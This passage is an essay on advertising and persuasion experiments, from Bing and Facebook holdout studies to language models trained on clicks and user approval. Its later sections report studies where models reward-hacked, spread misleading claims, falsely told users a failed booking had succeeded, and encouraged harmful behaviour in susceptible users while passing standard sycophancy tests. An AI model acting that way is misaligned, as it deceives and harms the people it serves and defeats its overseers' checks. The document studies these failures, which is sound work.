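Bing's record casts doubt on the derivation's assumption that extreme effects are very rare, as they are in a normal distribution. In 2012 an employee proposed what became the most lucrative idea in Bing's history, a different way of displaying the headlines of advertisements beside search results. Managers gave it a low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer tested it. Kohavi and Thomke say it raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without harming the main measures of users' experience.

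Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, examined about 1,505 Bing tests and found fat tails, meaning that very large effects, good and bad, are much more common than in a normal distribution with the same typical effect. In a later version of the work, quoted in the marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*, the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the historical gains.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, fit a distribution in which the typical effect of an idea is a few thousandths of one per cent. A Bing test on 20 million users has an error of about 0.02%, so a small measured gain is almost all luck, and an analyst should shrink it nearly to zero. A gain far larger than the error is probably real and needs little shrinking. If the effects followed a normal distribution, the right correction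 would instead remove the same proportion from every result.

Fat tails also make it more valuable to test more versions. With the tail that Azevedo and colleagues fitted, the largest of n effects grows roughly as n to the power 0.76, so testing ten times as many ideas makes the largest effect almost six times as large. With normally distributed effects, going from 10 versions to 100 improved the best by a factor of 1.6. Small audiences are also less of a problem when tails are fat, because a huge effect is visible even in a small test. Azevedo and colleagues concluded that Bing's tests were larger than necessary and that the company would profit from trying more ideas on fewer users each.

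It is unclear whether this applies to persuasion, and I think that is the main uncertainty in the calculation. Bing tested changes to its software, some of which altered what the product did. A thousand rewordings of one soap advertisement would differ much less from one another. The growth also has a limit, since a response rate can't exceed 100%. Upworthy's fourfold gap in clicks between two headlines for one story suggests that wording can also have large effects, at least when the weaker headline hides what the story offers. But clicking required no commitment from the reader.

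When a test shows a very large win, the measure itself also needs checking. Kohavi and Thomke explain that worse search results would make people search more often and click on more advertisements, which would raise Bing's share of searches and its revenue until users left. Bing's managers therefore decided to aim for fewer searches per task and more tasks per user. Automatic optimization for search share and short-term revenue would have favored the worse results.

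### Matching messages to personality

A version that loses on average may still be the best for some people. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues tested this in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), using three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected users who had "liked" pages that earlier questionnaire data had linked to extraversion, introversion or openness to new experience.

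In the largest campaign, for a beauty retailer, the researchers wrote separate advertisements for extraverts and introverts and showed both sets to both audiences. People who saw advertisements that matched their personality were about one and a half times as likely to buy. Across the three campaigns, matching produced up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored advertisements. The beauty campaign reached 3.1 million people but led to only 390 purchases, so matching would account for about one extra purchase per 20,000 people. These comparisons did not include a group that saw no advertising.

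Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in a letter to the same journal that the comparison wasn't a proper experiment. An advertising platform predicts which people in the advertiser's chosen audience are likely to respond to a particular advertisement and shows it mostly to them, rather than to a random sample. Two advertisements with the same target audience can therefore reach different kinds of people, which Braun and Schwartz (2025) call divergent delivery.

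Suppose the soap maker tests two headlines on a platform whose younger users click on 2% of soap advertisements and whose older users click on 1%, whatever the headline. The platform's software gives headline A an audience that is 80% younger users and headline B an audience that is 80% older users. A gets a click-through rate of 1.8% and B gets 1.2%, a relative lift of 50%, although the wording made no difference to anyone. A larger sample would make this false result look more certain, because the audiences would still differ.

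Unequal numbers of showings can reveal that a comparison was unfair. The paper on rounded buttons included a Google Ads comparison designed to split showings evenly. As Kohavi and colleagues point out, the curved advertisements got 65,495 showings and the angular ones got 83,331, a gap that chance could not produce. Even with equal numbers, the comparison could have been unfair, because the two groups could still have differed in age or interests.

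Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimization was "highly unlikely" to explain their results. Their crossed design, which showed each advertisement to both audiences, lends this some support. If Facebook had simply found better customers for one advertisement, that advertisement should have done better with both audiences. To imitate a matching effect, the software would have had to find better customers for the extravert advertisement among extraverts and for the introvert advertisement among introverts. That is less likely, but possible if the software learns separately from the clicks on each advertisement in each audience.

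Matching advertisements to personality plausibly helps, but the 50% figure is a poor guide to how much. People who like different pages also differ in age and taste, so even with perfect delivery, the advertisements might have suited those differences rather than personality. A chatbot could tailor its message to what someone has just typed, without guessing from page likes, and researchers can test that with proper random assignment.

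Divergent delivery may not matter much to an advertiser who will keep buying space on the same platform, because the platform will keep choosing the audience in the same way. But it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know which words persuade. If a reward model were trained on such results, its score for a headline would partly reflect who the platform had chosen to show it to.

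## Experiments with a no-advertising group: how much advertising changes behaviour

Platforms often show an advertisement to the people who were already most likely to buy. This causes an even larger error when an advertiser measures a campaign's total effect. A holdout, which is a randomly chosen group that isn't shown the advertisement, removes this error. Most of the sceptics' evidence about advertising comes from experiments that include a holdout.

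### What goes wrong without a holdout

Facebook sells advertising space in automatic auctions, which complicates the experiment. As Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) describe in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Facebook randomly divides the advertiser's target audience into a test group and a control group. When the advertiser wins an auction to reach someone in the control group, Facebook instead shows that person the runner-up's advertisement, the one they would have seen without the campaign.

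In one of the 15 experiments, a retailer ran a two-week campaign with an audience of 25.5 million, 30% of whom were in a control group that was not shown the ads. Facebook rescaled the purchase rates to keep them confidential, so only the ratios are meaningful. On the published scale, 45 of every 100,000 people in the test group bought something, against 33 in the control group, so the campaign caused 12 of the 45 purchases.

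Only 37% of the test group saw the advertisement, since some people did not visit Facebook and the retailer lost some auctions. Those 37,000 people made 29 purchases, and the other 63,000 made 16. The control group should contain the same mix of people, so about 16 of its 33 purchases came from people who would not have seen the advertisement and the other 17 from people who would have. Comparing 29 with 17 gives a relative lift of 73% among those who saw the advertisement, when calculated from unrounded figures.

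Without a control group, the retailer could compare only the 29 purchases and the 16, which came from two groups of people who already differed. Per person, those who saw the advertisement bought about 3.2 times as often as those who did not, an apparent lift of 216%. (The paper gives 316%, which is one rate as a percentage of the other, not the increase.) But those who saw it were also older and more often married, and 96% of them were women, compared with 88% of the rest. People who spend more time online also see more advertisements and buy more online, and Facebook designs its software to find likely buyers.

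The error can be far larger. In another of the 15 experiments, people who saw the advertisement bought about 40 times as often as those who did not, but the lift measured in the experiment was 2.4%, too small to distinguish confidently from zero. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, activity on Facebook and much else, their closest estimate of the lift was still 1,306%. Adjustment can also give too low an estimate. In a third experiment, it suggested that a campaign had reduced purchases, when it had probably raised them slightly.

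Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 large Facebook experiments and more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, but the better data did not solve the problem. One of their methods matched people who saw an advertisement with similar people who didn't, and the other used machine learning to predict both who would see it and who would buy.

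| Outcome | Median lift, holdout | Median estimate, matching | Median estimate, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 176% | 58% |
| Final steps, such as buying or registering | 5% | 64% | 24% |

At the final step, the median absolute effect was 0.02 percentage points, or one extra purchase or registration for every 5,000 people who saw the advertisement. Gordon and colleagues disclose that two of them worked part-time for Facebook to get access to the data and that the third is a Facebook employee who owns stock in its parent company. But Facebook had little to gain from a finding that common methods make its advertising look several times more effective than it is.

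Comparing sales before and after a campaign has a similar weakness. *Case Studies in Advertising* points out that firms tend to advertise in their best markets and busiest seasons, so the measured effect of the campaign includes growth that the firm already expected when it chose the date. A toy maker that advertises in December will see its sales rise regardless of the advertisement.

### How many people an experiment needs

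Random assignment removes the bias, but spending varies so much between customers that the effect of advertising is still hard to measure. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 experiments on Yahoo, in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on advertising. Most customers buy nothing from a given shop in a given fortnight, while a few spend hundreds of dollars. In a typical retail experiment, sales averaged $7 per person with a standard deviation of $75.

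Suppose that the advertising costs 14 cents per person and that the retailer keeps half of each sale as gross profit. To earn a 25% return on the advertising, the retailer needs 17.5 cents of extra profit per person, and therefore 35 cents of extra sales. This is a relative lift of 5%. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups' average sales, in dollars, is

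75 × √(2/n)

With a million people in each group, the standard error is 10.6 cents. The true effect is 3.3 times as large, so the experiment would detect it about 95% of the time. With 100,000 in each group, the standard error is 33.5 cents, nearly as large as the effect, and the retailer would fail to detect a very profitable campaign's effect about three times in four.

So far the retailer has learned only that the advertising had some effect. A campaign must raise sales by 28 cents per person to break even and by 35 cents to earn a 25% return, so telling a 25% return from a zero return means detecting a difference of 7 cents, a fifth of the 35-cent increase. Because precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, the retailer needs 25 times as many people, or 50 million in all. Telling a 10% return from zero with the same confidence would take more than 300 million people,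 close to the population of the United States.

The real experiments confirm this. Ten of the 25 were large enough to reliably distinguish a break-even campaign from one with no effect. Three could have distinguished a very high return of 50% from breaking even, and none could have distinguished a 10% return. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the median confidence interval for the return is more than 100 percentage points wide, so an advertiser could run an experiment on a million people and still not know whether it had lost half its money or made a 50% profit.

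Lewis and Rao also use this arithmetic to show that a small bias can ruin an estimate. If an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each sale earns $30, it pays for itself when one viewer in 6,000 buys because of it. They calculate that if viewers were 10% more likely than non-viewers to buy even without the advertisement, the bias would be 600 times the true effect. This is correct only if they mean ten percentage points. If 1% of non-viewers would buy and viewers were a tenth more likely to, at 1.1%, the bias would be six times the effect, which is still large enough to make the estimate useless.

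People in the industry have sometimes ignored the problem altogether. Lewis and Rao quote the president of comScore, which supplied data to advertisers. He wrote in 2008 that measuring online advertising was "straightforward" because one could compare the purchases of people who had seen an advertisement with those of people who hadn't, and he reported a 300% improvement. Lewis and Rao reply that if this were true, advertising space should cost at least ten times as much as it does.

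Their reply depends on an economic argument that also limits what the sceptics can conclude. Showing someone an online advertisement typically costs less than two cents. If it reliably earned much more than that, advertisers would bid the price up. Even an intensive campaign gets only about 2% of the attention a person gives to advertising. So we should expect a single campaign to have a small effect, and finding a small effect is weak evidence of how people would respond to an hour of someone's undivided attention.

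### Results from Google, eBay and television

Combining hundreds of experiments overcomes much of the noise. In the 432 Google experiments that the LessWrong readers argued over, Johnson and colleagues compared people who saw an advertisement with people in the control group who would have seen it. Google simulated the auctions to identify these people in the control group. This comparison excludes people the campaign could not have reached, whose purchases only add noise.

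The median campaign raised visits to the advertiser's website by 17% and conversions by 8%. The extra visitors were less interested than those who came unprompted. In the median campaign, a 10% lift in visits went with a 5% lift in conversions. An advertiser who assumed that sales rose in proportion to visits would therefore overestimate the effect of most campaigns.

Some of the visits would have happened later anyway. Johnson and colleagues followed 89 of the campaigns for four weeks after they ended. The median campaign attracted no further visitors in that time, though the average campaign added 6% to the visitors gained while it ran. In about a third of these campaigns, the gain in visits shrank steadily after the advertising stopped, as it would if the campaign had only prompted people to visit sooner. The soap maker would see the same pattern if customers used a coupon to stock up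 and then skipped their next purchase. The follow-up is weakened because Google lost track of people who deleted their cookies, the small files that identify a browser.

eBay paid for a large number of customers it already had. When someone typed "eBay" into a search engine, the company's paid link appeared near an unpaid link to the same site. To find out what the paid link added, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, tested what happened when eBay stopped buying it. Clicks to eBay from MSN, Microsoft's site, fell by 5.6%, as Blake and colleagues report in a supplement. But the season was changing too, so they used clicks from Google, where eBay was still paying, as a comparison. They concluded that advertising on the company's own name had no measurable short-term benefit.

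eBay tested its advertising on searches that didn't mention its name by switching the advertisements off in some of America's 210 media markets and leaving them on in others. New and infrequent customers responded to the advertisements. But most of the money went on frequent customers, whose purchases didn't depend on the advertising, and the average return was negative. A little-known shop might do better, since fewer people would find it without the paid link.

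Television is harder to study because a broadcaster sends the same advertisement to a whole region. In some older experiments, cable companies sent different amounts of advertising to different households. Johnson and colleagues summarise 292 such tests. Sales rose by a lenient statistical standard in 115 of them, compared with about 58 expected by chance alone.

*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) studied 288 brands, mostly of groceries and household goods, without an experiment. It compared neighbouring areas on opposite sides of the borders between television markets, where people see different amounts of advertising. For the median brand, doubling the advertising was associated with an increase in sales of only about 1%. More than 80% of brands were losing money on the last dollar they spent on advertising. These results concern adding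 to the advertising of established brands, and don't show what would have happened if those brands had never advertised.

### Political campaigns

Voters in a general election have usually heard of the candidates and have often long been loyal to a party, so they are harder to persuade than shoppers choosing a soap. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on canvassing, telephone calls, mail and advertising with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people vote for is zero.

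They found two kinds of exception. Some campaigns changed votes when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had invested heavily in finding the voters who would care. Others had an effect when they contacted voters long before the election and researchers measured opinions immediately, but it faded before election day. A test that measures opinion within minutes can therefore detect real persuasion that doesn't affect how people vote.

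Campaigns themselves run many tests of this immediate kind. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) analysed a complete archive, failures included, of 146 experiments that American campaigns ran on a testing platform called Swayable. The experiments covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 survey respondents. The effects were small, but some advertisements persuaded noticeably better than others, and common theories about what makes a message persuasive were poor at predicting which. Testing can therefore help a campaign identify its more persuasive advertisements in a way that experience alone would not. Respondents were shown the advertisements as part of a survey, so the results probably overstate the effect of the same advertisements on a busy screen at home.

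In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram Before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) created a true holdout group by removing political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the last six weeks of the campaign. The study included about 37,000 people on Facebook and 26,000 on Instagram. They detected no effect on political knowledge, turnout or opinions of the candidates. However, many of the removed advertisements were requests for money aimed at a party's own supporters, and users could still see political advertising elsewhere.

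### How a version can double the response when neither does much

The soap maker's headline B doubled the coupons but sold few extra bars. A larger example that includes costs shows when such an advertisement is profitable and what an experiment could detect. Suppose an online shop has three groups of a million people each. One group sees no advertisement, one sees version A, and one sees version B. The campaign costs $2,000 for each group that sees an advertisement, and the shop earns $15 from each purchase before that cost.

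| Group | Clicks | Purchases | Change in profit from advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advertisement | none | 10,000 | none |
| Version A | 1,000 | 10,100 | −$500 |
| Version B | 2,000 | 10,200 | +$1,000 |

Version B got twice as many clicks as A and caused twice as many extra purchases. It raised purchases by 2% compared with no advertisement and by 1% compared with A. A marketer and a sceptic could each describe the same advertisement using whichever of these figures suited their case.

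The shop could also detect some of these effects much more easily than others. The gap in clicks between the two versions is about 18 standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. B's 200 extra purchases are only 1.4 standard errors, because the number of purchases in a group this large typically varies by about 100 from chance alone. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of this size, the shop would need about four million people per group. Someone who works with click counts every day will naturally think the effects of wording are obvious, while an economist looking at sales from the same experiment might report no significant effect.

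One of the Facebook experiments comes close to this pattern. Gordon and colleagues found that a campaign multiplied visits to a particular web page by about 16 among people who saw the advertisement. The estimated increase in purchases was 1.3%, with a confidence interval from −5% to 8%. They suggest that such gaps arise because a page made for a campaign is hard to find without the advertisement, whereas anyone can buy from the shop without seeing it.

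The direct-response marketers are right that the choice between versions matters, since choosing B over A turned a loss into a profit. They are also right that an advertisement can be worth running even if it influences few people. If the shop showed version B to 100 million people and the results held, the advertisement would cause 20,000 purchases and earn the shop $100,000.

The sceptics are right that none of this amounts to control over people, since version B added only two purchases for every 10,000 people who saw it. They are also right to distrust sales figures calculated without a no-advertising group, because such figures were often wrong by a factor of three or more in the Facebook studies.

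On AI persuasion, I think both sides pay too little attention to who is affected. An average of one extra purchase per 5,000 people could mean a tiny effect on everyone or a strong effect on a few. At eBay, the advertisements worked on new customers but not on regular ones. If a message works mainly on people who are lonely, ill or in debt, its average effect could be too small for most experiments to detect even if it seriously harmed them. Small average effects also matter for collective decisions. A message that changed one vote in 5,000 would change 20,000 votes among 100 million voters, which can be enough to decide a close election.

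### Repeated exposure and the cost that short tests miss

People seem to respond less to advertising as they get used to it, and the decline in Upworthy's click rates is weak evidence of this. Lewis and Rao mention that firms keep campaigns short partly so they can replace advertisements before people start to ignore them. It is harder to show that the advertisements themselves cause the decline, because an ordinary test measures responses only while it runs.

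Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) solved this problem for Google's search advertisements in *Focusing on the Long-Term*. They wanted to know whether people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore advertisements in general, which they call ads blindness. In one of their methods, two randomly chosen groups see different advertising for a long period and then see the same advertising. The immediate effect of the difference then disappears, so if one group still clicks less, its members must have learned something during the earlier period.

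Another method gives results before the experiment ends. Each day, the experimenter shows the new advertising to a fresh set of users for that day only and compares them with people who have had it all along. Both groups see the same pages that day, so a difference in their click rates reflects past experience.

Suppose a search engine increases the number of advertisements on each page from two to four. With two, people click on each advertisement 2% of the time, which makes 40 clicks per 1,000 pages. With four, the rate per advertisement drops to 1.5% at once because the extra ones are less relevant, but total clicks rise to 60. A two-week test would show a 50% gain. If people then gradually learn that the advertisements are seldom useful, and the rate falls to 0.9% over six months, the search engine will get 36 clicks per 1,000 pages, fewer than the original 40.

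Google's users became less likely to click on advertisements after seeing or clicking on poor ones, and more likely to after good ones. An advertisement's quality depended on both its relevance and the usefulness of the page it linked to. Google responded by giving quality more weight in its auctions and by halving the amount of advertising on its mobile search pages. A short-term revenue test would probably have counted against reducing the advertising.

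A longer test will not always detect this loss, because the result also depends on how the experimenter assigns people. Upworthy chose a headline afresh for each browser session, so a regular visitor would see both winning and losing headlines. If misleading headlines made that visitor distrust the site, clicks would fall equally for every version in later tests, and comparing the versions would not reveal the drop. To detect it, Upworthy would have had to show the same people the same style of headline for months.

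A misleading advertisement can also harm other advertisers. A person who clicks on one and regrets it may ignore the next ten advertisements, most of which belong to other companies. The first advertiser keeps the sale, and its own tests would not measure what the others lost. Google could notice the loss because it sold space to all of them and had an interest in people continuing to click.

Short tests can also miss benefits. Johnson and colleagues cite a study of 42 television campaigns that had raised sales during a year of advertising. On average, the extra sales over the next two years were about equal to those in the first. But the study left out campaigns that had not raised sales in the first year, so we can infer little about them from its average.

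## Language models trained on clicks, sales and approval

A split test improves one message at a time. Developers can also use its results to train a language model, which affects every message the model writes afterwards, including messages about products that were never in a split test. Meta has done this with clicks on Facebook advertisements, and chatbot developers have done something similar with users' approval. In both cases the models got more of the response they were trained for. The evidence on what else changed in the text comes partly from simulations and partly from one well-known failure.

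### Advertisements from models with no response training

Models could already write competent advertisements without learning from people's responses. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) first asked 400 people to choose among one-line advertisements for a phone, some written by humans and some by GPT-3.5. People chose the model's lines 51.1% of the time, which is not reliably different from half. In a second study, 800 people each compared a complete advertisement by a human with one whose text and image came from newer models, and 59.1% preferred the models' version. But the second study used only four pairs of advertisements, so a better human designer might have reversed the result. It also measured preferences stated in a survey, not clicks or purchases.

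El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, used language models to write advertisements for a newspaper's travel article and ran them in live campaigns on Meta's platforms. The campaigns reached women, men, young adults and older adults in Britain. People in each group saw an image without text, a text written for everyone, or a text tailored to their group in one of three ways. The tailored texts did not consistently do better than the general text, and the image alone did about as well as either. Among older adults, 14% of the people reached by a text with a tone adapted to them reacted to it, compared with 19% for the general text.

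Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people, so the test could reliably detect a difference only if one version beat another by nearly seven percentage points, or roughly 30% in relative terms. Meta's software also chose who saw each version within a group, as El Fraihi and colleagues acknowledge, so this is another case of divergent delivery.

In a separate experiment, they set no target audience and found that wording alone changed who saw the advertisement. Men made up 63% of the people who saw the image without text, but 54% when the advertisement included text in a tone suited to women. Two of the three texts written for older adults instead reduced the share of viewers aged 55 or over from 14% to 8%. Wording can therefore change a click-through rate without persuading anyone, by changing who sees the advertisement.

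### How Meta trained AdLlama

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a language model that learned from what people had clicked on. Meta developed it for a tool that suggests variations on an advertisement's text. The advertiser can edit the suggestions, ignore them, or run up to five texts at once. The tool's earlier models imitated examples written by a larger language model and, later, by human contractors as well.

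The training data came from an older tool that advertisers had used to test several handwritten texts for one advertisement while keeping the image, title and target audience the same. Jiang and colleagues kept English texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times and paired those from the same advertisement, which gave them about 7 million pairs. In each pair, the text with the higher click-through rate counted as the winner.

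They used the pairs to train a reward model, with the same formula that developers use for human preferences between two answers. They had also tried training a model to predict the click-through rate directly, but that model ranked similar texts less accurately. On pairs left out of training, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A score of 57% may be fairly good, because many of the recorded winners must have won by luck. At a click-through rate of 3%, a text shown 2,000 times gets about 60 clicks, and chance typically moves that count by 13%. If the true differences between texts have a standard deviation of 5%, even a perfect judge of advertisements would pick the recorded winner only about 62% of the time. Facebook showed many of the texts more than 2,000 times, which raises the best achievable score.

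Divergent delivery is another possible source of error, because the older tool increasingly showed the texts that were doing best. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks to the text, but some of it could come from differences in who saw each text.

The last stage was reinforcement learning. The starting point was a small model, Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters, which Meta had already trained to imitate good advertisements. Training shifted this model towards the texts with the highest value of

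reward − β × drift − α × length

Drift (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The weights β and α set how heavily drift and length count. Jiang and colleagues added the length penalty because the model tended to write longer and longer texts.

Training reliably raised the score, but after a certain point the texts became irrelevant or repetitive, even with both penalties. The model had begun to exploit errors in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking or over-optimization. Jiang and colleagues therefore used a small number of human judgements and a second reward model, trained on different data, to choose a version from before that point.

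### The ten-week test

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the better of the two imitation models. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. After adjustment for differences between advertisers, AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.03). This is about one extra click for every 500 times an ad was shown.

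This effect is large compared with most website tests, but the estimate is imprecise. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Without the adjustment, total clicks divided by total showings is 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, but not more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also make the main result harder to interpret, because Meta's software favours the variations that perform best. Part of the gain could come from having more variations to choose from instead of from better writing.

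The test compared AdLlama with an imitation model, so it does not show that AdLlama writes better than a good copywriter. It also does not show that the extra clicks led to sales. Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks because purchases were too rare to give a usable signal. All of the researchers work or have worked for Meta.

AdLlama also went through only one round of training, on old advertisements written by humans. Jiang and colleagues propose training the model further on the results of its own advertisements, which would let it discover styles that no human had tried. The ten-week test is weak evidence about what would happen after many such rounds.

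The paper reports no measure of truthfulness. Advertisers have to approve each text before it runs, which should stop some false claims, but they profit from clicks too. If misleading texts won more often than accurate ones in the 7 million comparisons, the reward model would have given them higher scores, and the click-through rates in the test could not have revealed this.

### Why training can amplify a rare tactic

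The objective used for AdLlama makes it possible to calculate how much a misleading text would gain. To keep the calculation short, leave out the length penalty. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model writes text y, q(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximize the average, over the texts that the trained model writes, of

r(y) − β × ln(q(y) / p(y))

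The average of ln(q(y) / p(y)) is the drift. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one text to another can't bring any further gain, which means that this expression must have the same value for every text. Solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(r/β) and then rescales the results.

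Suppose that 2% of a model's advertisements for the soap maker contain an invented deadline, and that the reward model gives the honest 98% the same score and the other 2% a score 3β higher. The honest advertisements keep their weight of 0.98, while the weight of those with invented deadlines rises from 0.02 to 0.02 × e³, or about 0.40. Their share after training is 0.40 / (0.98 + 0.40), or about 29%.

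| Reward advantage of the misleading texts | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2% | 2% |
| 1β | 2% | 5% |
| 2β | 2% | 13% |
| 3β | 2% | 29% |
| 6β | 2% | 89% |

A smaller β means more optimization pressure. If the developer halves β, an advantage that was 3 times the old β is 6 times the new one, and the model uses invented deadlines almost every time. A second round of training at the original β, starting from the model the first round produced, has the same effect as halving β.

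Training can make a model produce misleading text much more often, even if that text is only slightly better at getting clicks. If β is 0.1, an advantage of 3β is only 0.3 points of reward, and a misleading text with that advantage would win about 57 of every 100 comparisons with an honest one.

The size of the rise also depends on what else the model could write. If another 10% of its texts gave an equally effective true reason to buy the soap, training would favour those just as strongly, and the invented deadlines would reach only 12%. A tactic the original model never uses stays at zero. The formula describes the optimum, which real training only approximates.

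Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same formula to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They point out that a tactic's average score may not predict whether it will spread, because the exponential gives much more weight to the highest scores. In the soap example, suppose misleading texts usually score 1β below honest ones, but one in a hundred scores 6β above. The misleading texts would score lower on average, but training would still raise their share from 2% to about 8%, and most of those would be the high-scoring ones.

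Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring reply from a growing number of candidates, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others, where corrections scored higher on average.

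### Simulated customers, voters and readers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition for an audience makes a model less truthful. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, each wrote competing versions of sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, then commented on the versions of each message and chose one.

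El and Zou trained each model on the winning versions. In the method shown below, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. A larger model, GPT-4o, then compared each new text with its source and flagged misleading claims. The first column of figures shows how often the simulated audience chose the trained model's text over the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Choices won | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
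|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading texts became more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. In the elections task, both models also produced more populist rhetoric, which rose from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's statements.

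The figures in the paper's abstract sound more dramatic, partly because they are relative changes. For sales and elections, they also pair an improvement from one model or training method with a rise in misleading text from another. The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. When GPT-4o graded the untrained model's pitches three times, its counts differed by more than that. Qwen's result on social media is much stronger, with posts containing false claims rising from about 17 to 49.

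The examples look more like careless invention than a strategy to deceive. One trained model described a watch case as soft and flexible silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Hopkins observed that buyers believe a specific claim more readily than a vague one. If simulated customers do the same, training would reward specific details, and a model may make them up when its source has none.

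El and Zou repeated the study with a second simulated audience, described by age, sex, education and income instead of by biographies. Misrepresentation in sales rose again, as did populism in elections, but false claims in elections did not rise on average. They compared the trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the change may come from the extra training and not from the audience's choices. A model trained on versions picked at random would have been a better comparison.

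They also checked one result with real people, who chose the trained Llama model's product description over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This was almost exactly the share among simulated customers, so the simulation predicted people's first impressions well in this one case.

But simulated customers never receive the watch case, so they can't find out what it is made of, return it or warn a friend. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications. Google's users learned to ignore advertising after clicking on poor advertisements, but the simulated audience can't learn this way because it doesn't remember earlier messages. The simulated voters chose between two statements rather than voting in an election, so the elections task is weaker evidence about persuasion than experiments that post-train a model for political persuasion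 and then measure real people's opinions. Closely related models played the audience and graded the texts, so both may miss the same problems.

### When only a few users are susceptible

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of what training on approval could do to the small models of the time. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely, and had it talk with simulated users who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. They trained the model on the rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

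In one setting, simulated users asked the model to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The users reacted badly when told of the error, and within a few rounds the model was telling them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and gave a thumbs up when it supported them, and the model learned to encourage them. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed similar behaviour.

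The researchers wrote these reactions into the instructions for the simulated users, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would react the same way. In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, most users rewarded sound advice and only a few rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. A short background text hinted at which kind of user the model was talking to, for example by suggesting that the user was gullible or depended on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving the others appropriate advice. The result held when the background text gave cues other than gullibility.

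The amplification formula helps explain why being rare protects these users so little. It applies separately to each conversation, because the model's probabilities depend on what the user has written. If a harmful reply has an advantage of 3β with susceptible users, it rises from 2% to 29% of the replies they get, whether they make up half of all users or one in fifty. A real model has to learn to tell users apart using limited data, so it might fail to pick out a very small group. Williams and colleagues saw little sign of this when susceptible users were 2% of the total.

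As in advertising experiments, the problem would be hard to see in an average over all users. If 2% of users get a harmful reply 29% of the time and nobody else ever does, about 0.6% of all replies are harmful. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, and its scores were no different from the original model's.

The researchers also had the trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It usually justified the harmful advice as being good for the user, even in cases designed to make that hard to argue. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is poor evidence of intent. Still, a developer who checked the reasoning for an open plan to manipulate people would often find none.

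### Rewarding honesty as well

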